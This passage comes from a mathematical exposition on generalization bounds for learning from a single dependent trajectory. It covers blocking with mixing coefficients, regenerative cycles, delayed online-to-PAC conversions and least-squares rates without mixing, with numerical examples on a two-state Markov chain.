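When the decay is exponential, $a$ only has to grow like $\log n$, so the rate matches the one for independent data up to a logarithmic factor. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026) prove a result of this kind for deep networks trained by gradient descent in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*. With exponentially $\beta$-mixing data, the exponent in their error rate can be made arbitrarily close to the best exponent for independent data.

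Algebraic decay gives a slower rate. If $\beta(k)$ falls like $k^{-r}$, holding fixed the penalty for treating the blocks as independent requires $a$ to grow like $n^{1/(1+r)}$, and the error shrinks only like $n^{-r/(2(1+r))}$. For $r=1/2$ this is $n^{-1/6}$. Yu's finer analysis of the blocks gives a faster rate of $n^{-s/(1+s)}$ when the coefficients decay slightly faster than $k^{-s}$. For $s=1/2$ this is $n^{-1/3}$.

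The error bound of 0.14 can fail with probability up to 0.095, the sum of 0.05 from Hoeffding's inequality and 0.045 from the dependence between blocks. The calculation uses only half the path. The discarded blocks obey the same bound, but using both halves doubles the failure probability. If we use both halves and require a total failure probability of 0.05, the best choice is $a=78$ with 64 blocks in each half, and the error bound rises to 0.18.

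Hoeffding's inequality also uses only the fact that each block average lies between 0 and 1, so it ignores that averaging 64 steps already removes some of the noise. For a loss of 1 in one state and 0 in the other, the variance formula from the first section and a normal approximation imply that the error of the average exceeds 0.036 one time in twenty. For independent data, the same approximation gives 0.008. Dependence therefore raises the error about fourfold on this chain, and the bound from the proof is another four or five times larger. Later work removes much of this second factor by using the variance of the block averages.

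### From one predictor to a whole class

For a trained predictor, the bound has to hold for the whole class. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, used blocks to carry over a standard measure of capacity. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak R_\mu$ of a class is the average, over $\mu$ independent inputs and $\mu$ random signs $\sigma_i$, of

$$\frac2\mu\,\sup_f\Big|\sum_{i=1}^\mu\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big| ,$$

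which is large if the class can match pure noise. Their theorem holds for losses between 0 and $M$ and any block length with $\delta>2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+\mathfrak R_\mu+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad\delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a),$$

where $\hat R(f)$ is the average loss over the full path.

The proof splits the path into odd and even blocks, bounds each half separately and replaces the blocks with independent ones. Changing one block then changes the largest gap between risk and training average by at most $M/\mu$, so the usual concentration inequality applies. To bound the expected gap, the proof groups points by their position within a block. Each group contains one point from every block, so it is a sample of $\mu$ independent points, and averaging over the blocks is the same as averaging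 over these groups. The complexity term is therefore that of a sample of size $\mu$, regardless of block length.

The bound for a whole class of functions is much larger than the 0.14 for a single predictor. For a class of $N$ functions with $\log N=100$ and losses up to 1, the standard bound on $\mathfrak R_\mu$ is 0.28 with 10,000 independent samples and 3.2 with 78 blocks, which is useless because the loss never exceeds 1. Getting back to 0.28 requires 10,000 blocks in each half. Keeping the term $2(\mu-1)\beta(a)$ below 0.025 then requires $a=123$, so the path must be about 2.5 million steps long.

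A second theorem by Mohri and Rostamizadeh replaces $\mathfrak R_\mu$ with an estimate computed from $\mu$ data points spaced $2a$ steps apart. They apply it to kernel classifiers, which are linear in a possibly infinite set of features. If $\beta(k)$ falls like $k^{-2}$, their bound shrinks like $n^{-1/8}$, so halving it takes 256 times as much data. Much of this slowness is avoidable, because it comes from bounding the complexity of $\mu$ points by a sum over all $n$ points of the path. Summing over only the $\mu$ points gives a term of order $1/\sqrt\mu$ and improves the rate to about $n^{-1/3}$, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data.

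### Cutting where the chain returns to a state

Blocks of fixed length are only nearly independent, but cutting a Markov chain at every visit to one chosen state gives exactly independent pieces. The chain's future depends on its past only through the current state, which is the same at every cut. The stretches between visits, called cycles, are therefore i.i.d., although their lengths vary. In a discrete chain, any state that keeps recurring works, and *Regenerative block empirical likelihood for Markov chains* (2011) suggests the most visited one.

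We can cut the two-state chain into independent cycles at its visits to $+1$. 95% of the cycles last a single step, and the rest include a stay at $-1$ that averages 20 steps. The mean length is 2, so 10,000 steps contain about 5,000 cycles, compared with 78 blocks, and treating the cycles as independent adds nothing to the failure probability. However, the cycles vary greatly in length, and the rare long ones cause most of the error. Computing the variance of the average loss from the cycles gives exactly the same 19-fold inflation as computing it from the covariances.

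The number of complete cycles in a path of fixed length is random and correlated with the cycles themselves, as *Rademacher complexity for Markov chains* (2018) points out. A long cycle leaves room for fewer others, so we cannot treat the cycles as an independent sample of known size. Banerjee and Alquier (2026), in *Self-normalized Bernstein Inequalities for Regenerative Processes and Applications to Learning Without Independence*, solve this by first including the unfinished cycle at the end of the path. The first $m$ cycles determine whether the $m$-th one crosses the end, which is enough for a martingale argument over a random number of cycles. They then remove the last cycle and bound the effect of removing it.

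Banerjee and Alquier's bound has the advantage of not requiring the mixing coefficient $\beta$. It uses the observed cycle lengths $\Delta_j$, a cutoff $u$ chosen in advance, and one unknown quantity, $\mathbb E[\Delta\,\mathbf 1\{\Delta>u\}]$, which is the contribution of cycles longer than $u$ to the mean cycle length. On the two-state chain with 10,000 steps, $u=100$ and failure probability 0.05, the bound is about 0.48, much weaker than the 0.18 from blocking. For long paths, they also prove a normal approximation with an estimated variance, which gives the 0.036 reported above.

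They show that the best possible error is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is now the mean cycle length, and call $n/m$ the effective number of observations. For our chain this would be 5,000, but the variance corresponds to only 526. The theorem assumes that a moment of the cycle length, of order slightly above two, is at most a constant times the same power of $m$. On this chain the mean squared length is 42 and $m^2=4$, so the constant is at least 10, and the rate $\sqrt{m/n}$ omits it.

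Long cycles also limit the method. If the probability of a cycle longer than $t$ falls like $t^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-(\alpha-1)/\alpha}$, which is Yu's rate with $s=\alpha-1$. The unknown term is then as large as the leading one, so we cannot ignore it. The two-region chain of the previous section has the same problem at any realistic path length, because a path that never leaves region A contains only short cycles, while the risk comes from a long cycle that has not been observed.

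### One path, every state and action

Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process*, use return times to learn a policy, aiming for the highest long-run reward per step without discounting. The next states recorded after each visit to a fixed state-action pair $(s,a)$ are i.i.d. draws from $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$, so the average of any function over them estimates its expected value at the next state, which the Bellman operator uses.

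The number of visits to each pair is again random, so the proof fixes a target of $M$ visits and stops counting once the path reaches it. Whether the $i$-th visit happens before the path ends is determined before the chain draws the next state, so it cannot bias that draw, and the usual exponential bound for $M$ independent samples still holds. A separate argument shows how long the path must be for every pair to reach its target.

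With probability at least $1-\delta$ their value-based method finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward after a number of steps of order

$$t_{\text{hit}}+\frac{t_{\text{cov}}\,\|Q^*\|_{\text{sp}}}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\|Q^*\|_{\text{sp}}^2}{d_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. Here $t_{\text{hit}}$ is the expected time to reach the states that keep recurring, $t_{\text{cov}}$ the expected time to visit all their state-action pairs, $d_{\min}$ the smallest long-run frequency of such a pair, and $\|Q^*\|_{\text{sp}}$ the gap between the largest and smallest optimal values. No mixing time appears. The alternating chain of the previous section never mixes, so blocking gives nothing, yet it returns to each state every second step.

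The method sets its parameters from these constants, although a variant needs none of them if some policy can lead from any state to any other. The main restriction is the factor $1/d_{\min}$, which is at least the number of recurring state-action pairs. With a million pairs, $\|Q^*\|_{\text{sp}}=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the last term alone is at least $10^{10}$ steps. The method learns a separate table entry for each pair, and Lee and colleagues leave function approximation to future work.

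On a continuous space, the path never returns to exactly the same state, so Nummelin splitting creates artificial return times. It requires a region $S$, a number $\epsilon>0$ and a distribution $\Gamma$ such that, from every point of $S$, the next state is drawn from $\Gamma$ with probability at least $\epsilon$. At each visit to $S$, the method flips a coin with success probability $\epsilon$. On success, it draws the next state from $\Gamma$ regardless of the current position, which makes the path from that state onward independent of the earlier path. This construction preserves the distribution of the chain's path, but using it to cut a recorded path requires knowing $S$ and $\epsilon$.

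In high dimension, cuts become very rare. For example, 20 independent copies of the autoregressive process $Z_t=0.5Z_{t-1}+\eta_t$ form a 20-dimensional chain that forgets its start within a few dozen steps, but even with the best box around the origin as $S$, a cut happens about once in 200 million steps. If we give the chain several steps to forget its state, $\epsilon$ increases, but neighbouring blocks then depend on each other, as *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes* (2007) notes.

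### Bounding the error through a delayed game

Another approach treats generalization as a game that a second, imaginary learner plays along the path. Before step $t$ this player chooses a distribution over predictors. It then pays, for each predictor $w$ in proportion to its weight, the cost $c_t(w)=\ell(w,Z_t)-L(w)$, the loss at step $t$ minus the risk. For any training method, the gap between the risk and the training average of the result is exactly

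$$\frac{\text{Regret}}n-\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n(\text{player's cost at step }t),$$

where the regret is the player's total cost minus the total cost of the trained predictor. Online learning theory bounds the regret for every possible data sequence, so this part needs no independence. The second part is harmless for independent data, because the player commits before seeing $Z_t$ and its expected cost is zero.

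On a trajectory the player can anticipate $Z_t$ from $Z_{t-1}$. Abélès, Clerico and Neu (2024), in *Generalization bounds for mixing processes via delayed online-to-PAC conversions*, therefore let it use only data up to step $t-d$. Let $\phi_d$ bound how far the expected loss of any predictor can fall below its risk, given everything up to $d$ steps earlier. For losses in $[0,1]$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

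$$\text{gap}\le\frac{\text{Regret}_d}n+\phi_d+\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The delay raises the regret from $R(n)$ to at most $d\,R(n/d)$, because the proof runs $d$ copies of the player in turn, each responsible for every $d$-th step. The game is used only in the proof, and the bound applies to whatever method produced the predictor. Capacity enters through the regret. With exponential weights, a standard online algorithm, the capacity term is the relative entropy between the trained distribution over predictors and a prior chosen in advance, which is at most $\log N$ for a uniform prior on $N$ functions.

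The dependence term adds to the error. Blocking instead multiplies it by the number of blocks and adds it to the failure probability. The delay can therefore be shorter than a block, and the bound uses every step. For one fixed predictor, the regret is zero, and the square root can be half as large because the loss has range 1. On the two-state chain with 10,000 steps, the best delay is 38 and the bound is 0.085, compared with 0.18 for blocking at the same total failure probability. When $\phi_d$ falls like $d^{-r}$, Abélès and colleagues obtain the rate $n^{-r/(1+2r)}$. For $r=1$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for blocking with Hoeffding's inequality.

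The condition on $\phi_d$ is weaker than mixing in one respect, because it concerns only the expected loss. If the loss is an independent part plus a small, slowly changing disturbance, $\phi_d$ shrinks with the size of the disturbance but $\beta$ does not. The condition is stricter than $\beta$-mixing in another respect, because it has to hold after every past, as with the coefficient $\phi(k)$, while $\beta(k)$ averages over pasts. A $\beta$-mixing process can therefore violate it, although Abélès and colleagues describe it as a relaxation of $\beta$-mixing. For example, the autoregressive process can violate it when the loss is 1 near the origin and 0 elsewhere, because the process can start far from the origin.

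*Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (Chatterjee, Mukherjee and Sethi, 2024) uses the same game without a delay. It requires the player to be stable, meaning that its choices change little from one step to the next, but does not require this of the training method. Abélès and colleagues point out that this argument also needs losses that vary smoothly with the predictor, and that the delay makes both conditions unnecessary.

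### Where blocking fails

A short trajectory gives too few blocks for a useful error bound. Suppose we have 500 steps of the two-state chain and allow treating the blocks as independent to add at most 0.05 to the failure probability. We then get six blocks of length 38 and an error bound of 0.50 for a single predictor.

The user also has to know $\beta$ at the chosen block length. Because of sampling noise, an estimate from the same 10,000 steps would put $\beta(64)$ at about 0.012 on average, when the true value is 0.0006. Dependence would then appear to add 0.95 to the failure probability instead of 0.045. Underestimating $\beta$ is worse because nothing reveals the error. If the chain switched with probability 0.025 and we assumed 0.05, the true addition at $a=64$ would be 1.44, and the bound of 0.14 would carry no guarantee. According to *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data*,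 Adams and Nobel proved that training averages converge uniformly to the risk for every ergodic process if the class has finite VC dimension, another measure of capacity. This result needs no mixing rate, but the convergence may be arbitrarily slow, so it gives no bound at a fixed $n$.

Slow mixing multiplies the amount of data required. For the two-region chain, getting 78 blocks with the same allowance for dependence takes a block length of about 33,000 and a path of 5.2 million steps. Maurer (2023), in *Generalization for slowly mixing processes*, avoids this multiplication by using the largest training loss instead of the average. If the loss cannot change faster than $L$ per unit of distance, its value at a new point is at most its value at the nearest recorded point plus $L$ times the distance. The risk is therefore at most the largest training loss, plus a term for how far later points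 of the path fall from points at least $\tau$ steps earlier, plus $\phi(\tau)$ and a remainder of order $1/(n-\tau)$. Overestimating $\tau$ then adds only the extra steps to the path length required. The bound is useful only if the training loss is close to zero everywhere, apart from a few outliers, and the data lie on a simple, low-dimensional set, since new points otherwise stay far from old ones.

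Blocking also lowers the effective sample size when dependence does not increase the variance of an average. Suppose we average a quantity that has an independent random sign at every step and size 1 in state $+1$ and 0.1 in state $-1$. Its values at different times are uncorrelated, so the average has the same variance as with independent data. But the size determines the state, so $\beta(k)$ is still $0.5\cdot0.9^k$, and blocking still reduces 10,000 steps to 78 observations.

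## Least squares when the model is correct

Suppose we want to predict the next state of the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05. The best prediction from $X_t$ is $0.9X_t$, so a model of the form $aX_t$ is correct with $a=0.9$. Because $X_t^2=1$, the least-squares estimate of $a$ is the average of the products $X_tX_{t+1}$, each of which is $+1$ if the chain stays and $-1$ if it switches. The chain switches independently at each step, so the estimate from 10,000 steps has a standard error of 0.0044, the same as from 10,000 independent pairs. The same path estimates the mean state only as well as 526 independent draws would.

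The example belongs to a general model,

$$Y_t=f^*(X_t)+W_t,$$

in which the class contains $f^*$ and $W_t$ is martingale difference noise, with mean zero given everything up to and including $X_t$. Here $Y_t=X_{t+1}$ and $W_t=X_{t+1}-0.9X_t$. The regression targets of fitted Q-iteration also have this form if the current estimate $Q$ doesn't depend on the data.

Ziemann and Tu prove a bound for this model by splitting the error of the fitted function into two parts. The first is the function's distance from $f^*$ on the recorded inputs, which comes from the noise. The second is the difference between that distance and the distance on a fresh trajectory. Their proof uses mixing only to bound the second part.

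### The noise averages out without mixing

Let $h=\hat f-f^*$ be the error of the least-squares fit. The fit has a training loss no larger than that of $f^*$, so $\sum(W_t-h(X_t))^2\le\sum W_t^2$. Expanding the square gives $\sum h(X_t)^2\le 2\sum W_th(X_t)$. Doubling both sides and subtracting $\sum h(X_t)^2$ gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}h(X_t)^2\le\frac1T\sum_{t}\big[4W_th(X_t)-h(X_t)^2\big].$$

Since $h$ depends on the noise, the proof replaces the right-hand side with its largest value, $M_T$, over all differences $f-f^*$ with $f$ in the class.

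To bound $M_T$ for a class of $N$ functions, assume that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, in the sense that $\mathbb E[e^{uW_t}\mid\text{past}]\le e^{u^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $u$. Fix one $h$ and let $\lambda=1/(8\sigma^2)$. Once the past up to $X_t$ is given, $h(X_t)$ is a known number, so

$$\mathbb E\Big[e^{\lambda(4W_th(X_t)-h(X_t)^2)}\,\Big|\,\text{past}\Big]\le e^{8\lambda^2\sigma^2h(X_t)^2-\lambda h(X_t)^2}=1 .$$

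Apply this to the last step, then to the one before it, and so on back to the start. The exponential of $\lambda$ times the whole sum then has mean at most 1. For $N$ functions, the mean of the largest exponential is at most $N$, so the largest sum has mean at most $8\sigma^2\log N$ and

$$\mathbb E M_T\le\frac{8\sigma^2\log N}{T}.$$

The argument does not use the distribution of the inputs, so the bound holds even if $X_{t+1}=X_t$ for all $t$. Least squares then estimates $f^*$ at the single recorded input as fast as with independent data, but the data give no information about $f^*$ at other inputs.

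$f^*(X_t)$ must be the mean of the target given the whole past, not just given $X_t$. Suppose $X_t$ is a camera frame that does not show a vehicle's speed. The best prediction from one frame is then too low for as long as the vehicle is moving fast, so its errors are correlated from step to step. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) calls this requirement strong realizability and replaces it with a condition that also covers some wrong models.

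### Linear systems, where slow mixing does not hurt

The idea that mixing might not matter came from the study of linear dynamical systems, $X_{t+1}=AX_t+\eta_t$, with independent normal noise $\eta_t$ and an unknown matrix $A$. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, showed that least squares recovers $A$ from one trajectory at a nearly optimal rate. In one dimension, where the matrix is a number $a$, the estimation error is

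$$\hat a-a=\frac{\sum_tX_t\eta_t}{\sum_tX_t^2}.$$

The closer $a$ is to 1, the more slowly the system mixes and the larger its states become, with stationary variance $\sigma^2/(1-a^2)$. Larger states make $a$ easier to estimate from noisy data, and the standard error of $\hat a$ is about $\sqrt{(1-a^2)/T}$. With 10,000 steps, that is 0.0087 for $a=0.5$ and 0.0014 for $a=0.99$. A bound that divides the sample size by the mixing time would give the opposite order. The excess risk in predicting the next state is the squared error of $\hat a$ times the variance of the state, which is about $\sigma^2/T$ for both systems, so slow mixing makes no difference to prediction.

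For $d$-dimensional states, let $G_k=\sum_{s<k}A^s(A^s)^\top$, which measures how far $k$ steps of noise spread the state in each direction. If no eigenvalue of $A$ exceeds 1 in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat A-A\|\le C\sqrt{\frac{d\log(d/\delta)+\log\det(G_TG_k^{-1})}{T\,\lambda_{\min}(G_k)}},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and $k$ is any block length for which $T/k$ is at least a constant times the numerator. The bound covers a random walk, which never mixes.

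The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues must show that the states are large enough in every direction. It uses a small-ball condition, which requires that, given the past up to any time, the state's component in each direction exceeds a certain size with probability at least $p$, averaged over the next $k$ steps. For normal noise, $p=3/20$ works. The probability that the sum of squares in a fixed direction is too small is then at most $e^{-\lfloor T/k\rfloor p^2/8}$. The proof uses blocks of $k$ steps here but not to handle the noise, so the block length does not reduce the sample size in the final rate. The proof also bounds $\sum X_t\eta_t$ relative to the random size $\sqrt{\sum X_t^2}$, because bounding the two separately gives worse results as the system slows down.

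They prove a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors when the matrix is a rotation multiplied by a number $\rho$, unless $\rho$ is within about $d/T$ of 1. *Long-Context Linear System Identification* (2024) extends the result to systems in which the next state depends on the last $p$ states. A bound based on mixing would include an extra factor $\max(1/(1-\rho),p)$, which is 100 for $\rho=0.99$ and $p=10$. The constant in the paper's rate does not depend on this factor.

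Least squares can learn a linear system without mixing because a wrong matrix gives wrong predictions at almost every state, so it matters little which states the trajectory visits. A neural network can be right in one region and wrong in another, so its errors show up in the data only if the trajectory reaches a region where it is wrong.

### Comparing errors in one direction

Let $m_2(h)$ be the expected average of $h(X_t)^2$ over a trajectory, which for $h=\hat f-f^*$ is the excess risk that Ziemann and Tu bound. They choose a radius $r$ and show that, with high probability, every $h$ with $m_2(h)\ge r^2$ satisfies

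$$\frac1T\sum_th(X_t)^2\ \ge\ \tfrac18\,m_2(h).$$

If this holds, a fit that is close to $f^*$ on the recorded inputs is also close to it on a fresh trajectory. The proof does not need the reverse inequality, because overestimating the error on the recorded inputs does no harm. It only has to rule out paths on which a large error looks small. This is easier than bounding the average in both directions, because a few extreme values of $h^2$ can push the average far above its mean but not far below it.

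The tool is an inequality by Samson for nonnegative functions. With $m_4(h)$ for the expected average of $h(X_t)^4$ and $\Gamma$ for the dependency matrix, it reads

$$\mathbb E\,e^{-\lambda\sum_th(X_t)^2}\le\exp\!\Big(-\lambda T m_2(h)+\tfrac12\lambda^2\|\Gamma\|^2\,T m_4(h)\Big).$$

Choosing the best $\lambda$ shows that the path average of $h^2$ is at most half its mean with probability at most

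$$\exp\Big(-\frac{T\,m_2(h)^2}{8\,\|\Gamma\|^2\,m_4(h)}\Big).$$

The ratio $m_4/m_2^2$ is large when $h$ is concentrated on rare inputs. If $h$ is 1 on a region that the trajectory visits with probability $q$ and 0 elsewhere, the ratio is $1/q$. The trajectory hypercontractivity condition limits this concentration by requiring

$$m_4(h)\le C\,m_2(h)^\alpha$$

for some constant $C$ and an exponent $\alpha$ between 1 and 2. With $\alpha=2$, the probability bound becomes $e^{-T/(8C\|\Gamma\|^2)}$, whatever the size of $h$.

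On a finite state space, the condition holds with $\alpha=2$ for every class of functions, and $C$ is one divided by the smallest probability of any state at any time. $C$ is 2 for the two-state chain started in equilibrium and 20 for the two-room example of the first section, where the far room has probability 5%. With a million equally likely states, $C$ is a million.

Bounded functions always satisfy the condition with $\alpha=1$, because $|h|\le B$ implies $h^4\le B^2h^2$. Smooth functions allow a value between 1 and 2. Suppose the inputs fill a $d$-dimensional region fairly evenly and no $h$ changes faster than a fixed rate. If the largest error is $u$, the error stays of order $u$ over a distance proportional to $u$, so $m_2$ is at least of order $u^{d+2}$. Since $m_4\le u^2m_2$, this gives $\alpha=1+2/(d+2)$, which is 1.67 in one dimension and 1.17 in ten.

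### The three terms of the bound

If no $h$ exceeds $B$ in size, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\,m_2(\hat f-f^*)\le 8\,\mathbb E M_T+r^2+B^2\,|\mathcal F_r|\exp\Big(\frac{-T\,r^{4-2\alpha}}{8\,C(r)\,\|\Gamma\|^2}\Big).$$

The first term is the effect of the noise and does not involve $\|\Gamma\|$. Its factor of 8 comes from the one-sided comparison.

The second term covers functions within $r$ of $f^*$, for which the proof makes no comparison. The person applying the theorem chooses $r$, and a sensible choice makes $r^2$ no larger than the noise term.

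The third term is $B^2$, the largest possible error when the comparison fails, times the probability that it fails. $\mathcal F_r$ is a finite set of functions of size $r$ that approximates all others of that size to within $r/\sqrt8$. The hypercontractivity condition has to hold only on this set, so its constant may depend on $r$. Covering only the functions of size $r$ is enough if the class of differences contains every scaled-down copy of each of its members, because scaling a larger function $h$ down to size $r$ does not change the comparison. Adding these copies to a class that lacks them increases the logarithm of its covering number only slightly.

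After a burn-in, the third term is negligible and the bound has the same rate as for independent data. If the class has a fixed number of parameters and $\alpha=2$, this holds even when the matrix norm grows with $T$, within the limit given earlier. Ziemann and Tu call this learning with little mixing.

### Why boundedness alone is not enough

With $\alpha=1$ the exponent is $Tr^2/(8B^2\|\Gamma\|^2)$, so it shrinks with $r$. It has to exceed $\log|\mathcal F_r|$ to make the failure probability small, which requires

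$$r^2\ \ge\ \frac{8B^2\|\Gamma\|^2\log|\mathcal F_r|}{T}.$$

The second term of the bound now has the same order in $T$ as the noise term, but with the sample size divided by $\|\Gamma\|^2$. More data does not remove this factor. Ziemann and Tu's corollary for this case contains an even higher power of $\|\Gamma\|^2$ because they choose $r$ suboptimally.

Some of this loss is real. For example, if a chain repeats its input with probability 0.95 and otherwise draws a fresh one from a continuous distribution, a path of $T$ steps contains only about $T/20$ distinct inputs. If the noise is small and the class contains functions that differ from the true one only on arbitrarily small regions, the accuracy depends on the number of distinct inputs, so dependence reduces the effective sample size by a factor of about 20 even though the model is correct.

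For $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, the deflation disappears from the rate, but the burn-in can be very long. With a fixed number of parameters and $r^2$ of order $1/T$, the exponent is proportional to $T^{\alpha-1}/\|\Gamma\|^2$, so the burn-in grows like $(\|\Gamma\|^2)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$. For the smooth functions above, the power $1/(\alpha-1)$ is $(d+2)/2$. With $\|\Gamma\|^2=380$, as for the two-state chain, this alone contributes a factor of about 7,400 in one dimension and $3\times10^{15}$ in ten. In ten dimensions, the theorem therefore gives the rate for independent data only when the trajectory is too long to record.

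### How long the burn-in is for the two-state chain

The two-state chain is the most favourable case, with $\alpha=2$, $C=2$ and $\|\Gamma\|^2$ at most about 380. The exponent in the third term is

$$\frac{T}{8\cdot2\cdot380}=\frac{T}{6{,}080},$$

which is only 1.6 at 10,000 steps and 16 at 100,000. A function on this chain is just a pair of numbers, and 13 functions are enough for $\mathcal F_r$. If $B=1$, the third term is therefore $13\,e^{-T/6{,}080}$. At 10,000 steps this is 2.5, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 1. At 100,000 steps it is about one in a million. With noise of variance 1 that is independent of the path, the noise term $8\,\mathbb EM_T$ is at most $64/T$, and the third term drops below this at about 57,000 steps.

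For a path of $T$ steps, the theorem bounds the probability that the one-sided comparison fails by $13\,e^{-T/6{,}080}$. The chain's mixing time is 7 steps, so the path must grow by about 870 mixing times to shrink this bound by a factor of $e$. The actual probability falls much faster. On this chain, the comparison fails only if the path spends less than 1/16 of its time in one of the two states. For a path of 300 steps, or 43 mixing times, the probability of that is below one in 10,000. The theorem's bound gets that low only after about 72,000 steps, so its burn-in is more than 200 times too long here.

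Much of the excess comes from the squared matrix norm. When the correlation at lag $k$ is $\rho^k$, this square is about $4/(1-\rho)^2$, while the variance of an average increases only by a factor of about $2/(1-\rho)$. For our chain, these are 380 and 19. If the chain switched ten times less often, the theorem's burn-in would grow about a hundredfold and the actual burn-in about tenfold. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) has the same quadratic dependence on $1/(1-\rho)$ in a bound for one-step prediction, and describes it as unlikely to be optimal for the same reason.

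A richer class lengthens the burn-in further, because the exponent has to exceed $\log|\mathcal F_r|$. If $\log|\mathcal F_r|=100$ and the other constants stay the same, the third term falls below $B^2$ only after 608,000 steps. At a million steps the third term is negligible, and for a finite class with $\log N=100$ the noise term is at most $0.0064\,\sigma^2$. With blocking, it took 2.5 million steps to bring the complexity term for a class of that size down to 0.28.

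### Nonlinear systems and a simulation

Ziemann and Tu also apply the theorem to systems with normal noise, whose states are unbounded. In such systems, as in the autoregressive process, $\phi(k)$ can equal 1 at every lag, and the matrix norm then grows in proportion to $T$. They therefore replace every noise vector longer than a certain radius with zero, which keeps the states bounded. The radius grows like $\sqrt{\log T}$, so the altered trajectory almost always coincides with the original.

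For stable linear systems, the general theorem gives an excess risk of order $d^2/T$, the best possible rate. If the influence of the current state shrinks by a factor $\rho$ per step, the burn-in grows like $1/(1-\rho)^4$, up to logarithms. The analysis by Simchowitz and colleagues requires a burn-in of only about $d/(1-\rho)$ steps. For a one-dimensional system with $\rho=0.99$, these expressions equal $10^8$ and 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. The general theorem also doesn't cover the random walk, because it requires the influence of the starting state to fade.

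The more novel application is to generalized linear systems,

$$X_{t+1}=\varphi(AX_t)+HV_t,$$

where $V_t$ is standard normal noise, $H$ is an invertible matrix, and $\varphi$ is a known function applied to each coordinate. This is a one-layer network with a known activation function. Ziemann and Tu assume that the slope of $\varphi$ lies between some $\zeta>0$ and 1 and that the system is stable. The excess risk is then of order $\|H\|^2d^2/T$ after the burn-in, with the stability constant only inside a logarithm. By their comparison, earlier bounds on the error in $A$ by Sattar and Oymak and by Foster and co-authors grow like $1/(1-\rho)^3$ and $1/(1-\rho)$. A bound by Kowshik and co-authors already avoids this factor and also covers slightly unstable systems. All three analyse specific gradient-based algorithms, whereas Ziemann and Tu analyse the exact least-squares minimizer. Finding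 that minimizer is in general a nonconvex problem.

They tested the prediction on a 25-dimensional system of this kind. The activation function was a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and halves negative ones. Roughly half the eigenvalues of $A$ were $\rho$ and the rest $\rho/3$, with $\rho$ either 0.9 or 0.99. For comparison, they built a data set of independent samples by simulating a separate trajectory for every time step $t$ and keeping only its state at time $t$, together with a fresh target. The inputs at each time have the same distribution as on the single trajectory, so any difference in error comes from dependence. They fitted $A$ by numerical optimization on 20 training sets of each kind and measured the excess risk on 1,000 new trajectories.

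As $T$ grew, the error from the single trajectory approached the error from the independent data. This took longer for $\rho=0.99$ than for $\rho=0.9$, as the theory predicts. But in the simulation, the single-trajectory error reached the independent-data error long before the end of the theorem's burn-in. Without constants and logarithms, the burn-in for this system is $d^4/\big(\zeta^4(1-\rho^2)^6\big)$, which is about $10^{11}$ steps for $\rho=0.9$ and $10^{17}$ for $\rho=0.99$.

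## What dependence costs when the model is wrong

The bounds for a correct model require the noise to be a martingale difference sequence. When the class doesn't contain the true function, the errors of its best member depend partly on the state, and that part is correlated from step to step along a trajectory.

Take the two-state chain with switching probability 0.05 and let the target be $Y_t=X_t+W_t$. The noise $W_t$ has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent over time and of the path. A class with a separate value for each state contains the truth, $f^*(x)=x$. Least squares predicts in each state the average of the targets recorded there. If the path spends $n_+$ steps in $+1$ and $n_-$ steps in $-1$, these averages have error variances $1/n_+$ and $1/n_-$. Each state has probability one half, so the expected excess risk is

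$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac1{n_+}+\frac1{n_-}\Big]\approx\frac2n .$$

Slow switching matters only because it makes $n_+$ vary more. Expanding $1/n_+$ around $n/2$ gives $\frac2n(1+\frac{19}n)$ on the trajectory and $\frac2n(1+\frac1n)$ for independent data, a difference of 0.2% at 10,000 steps.

Now allow only constant predictions. The targets have mean zero, so the best constant is 0, and predicting $c$ has excess risk $c^2$. Least squares chooses the average target, which is the average state plus the average noise. The expected excess risk is therefore

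$$\frac{19}n+\frac1n=\frac{20}n$$

on the trajectory and $\frac1n+\frac1n=\frac2n$ for independent draws. With 10,000 samples these are 0.002 and 0.0002. The smaller class has ten times the excess risk of the larger one on the same path, although the two are equally good on independent data.

The best constant leaves the residual $X_t+W_t$, whose correlation at lag $k$ is $0.5\cdot0.9^k$. Each visit of $X_t$ to $+1$ lasts 20 steps on average and pulls the fitted constant upward throughout. The best predictor in the larger class leaves only $W_t$, which is uncorrelated over time.

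### Effective sample size from the long-run variance

Let $f_*$ be the best function in the class and $W_t=Y_t-f_*(X_t)$ its residual, which need not have mean zero given $X_t$. For a direction $h$ in which the fit can move away from $f_*$, let $V_t=W_t\,h(X_t)/\|h\|$, where $\|h\|^2=\mathbb E\,h(X)^2$. The average of $V_t$ over the path determines how far chance moves the fit in that direction. For a stationary path the variance of this average is about $v_\infty/n$, where

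$$v_\infty=\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\operatorname{Cov}(V_0,V_k)$$

is the long-run variance. The effective sample size, here the number of independent samples that would give the same accuracy, is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=n\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V_0)}{v_\infty}.$$

For 10,000 steps of the example this gives:

| What least squares may adjust | Variance of $V_0$ | Long-run variance | Effective sample size |
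|---|---|---|---|
| One value per state | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
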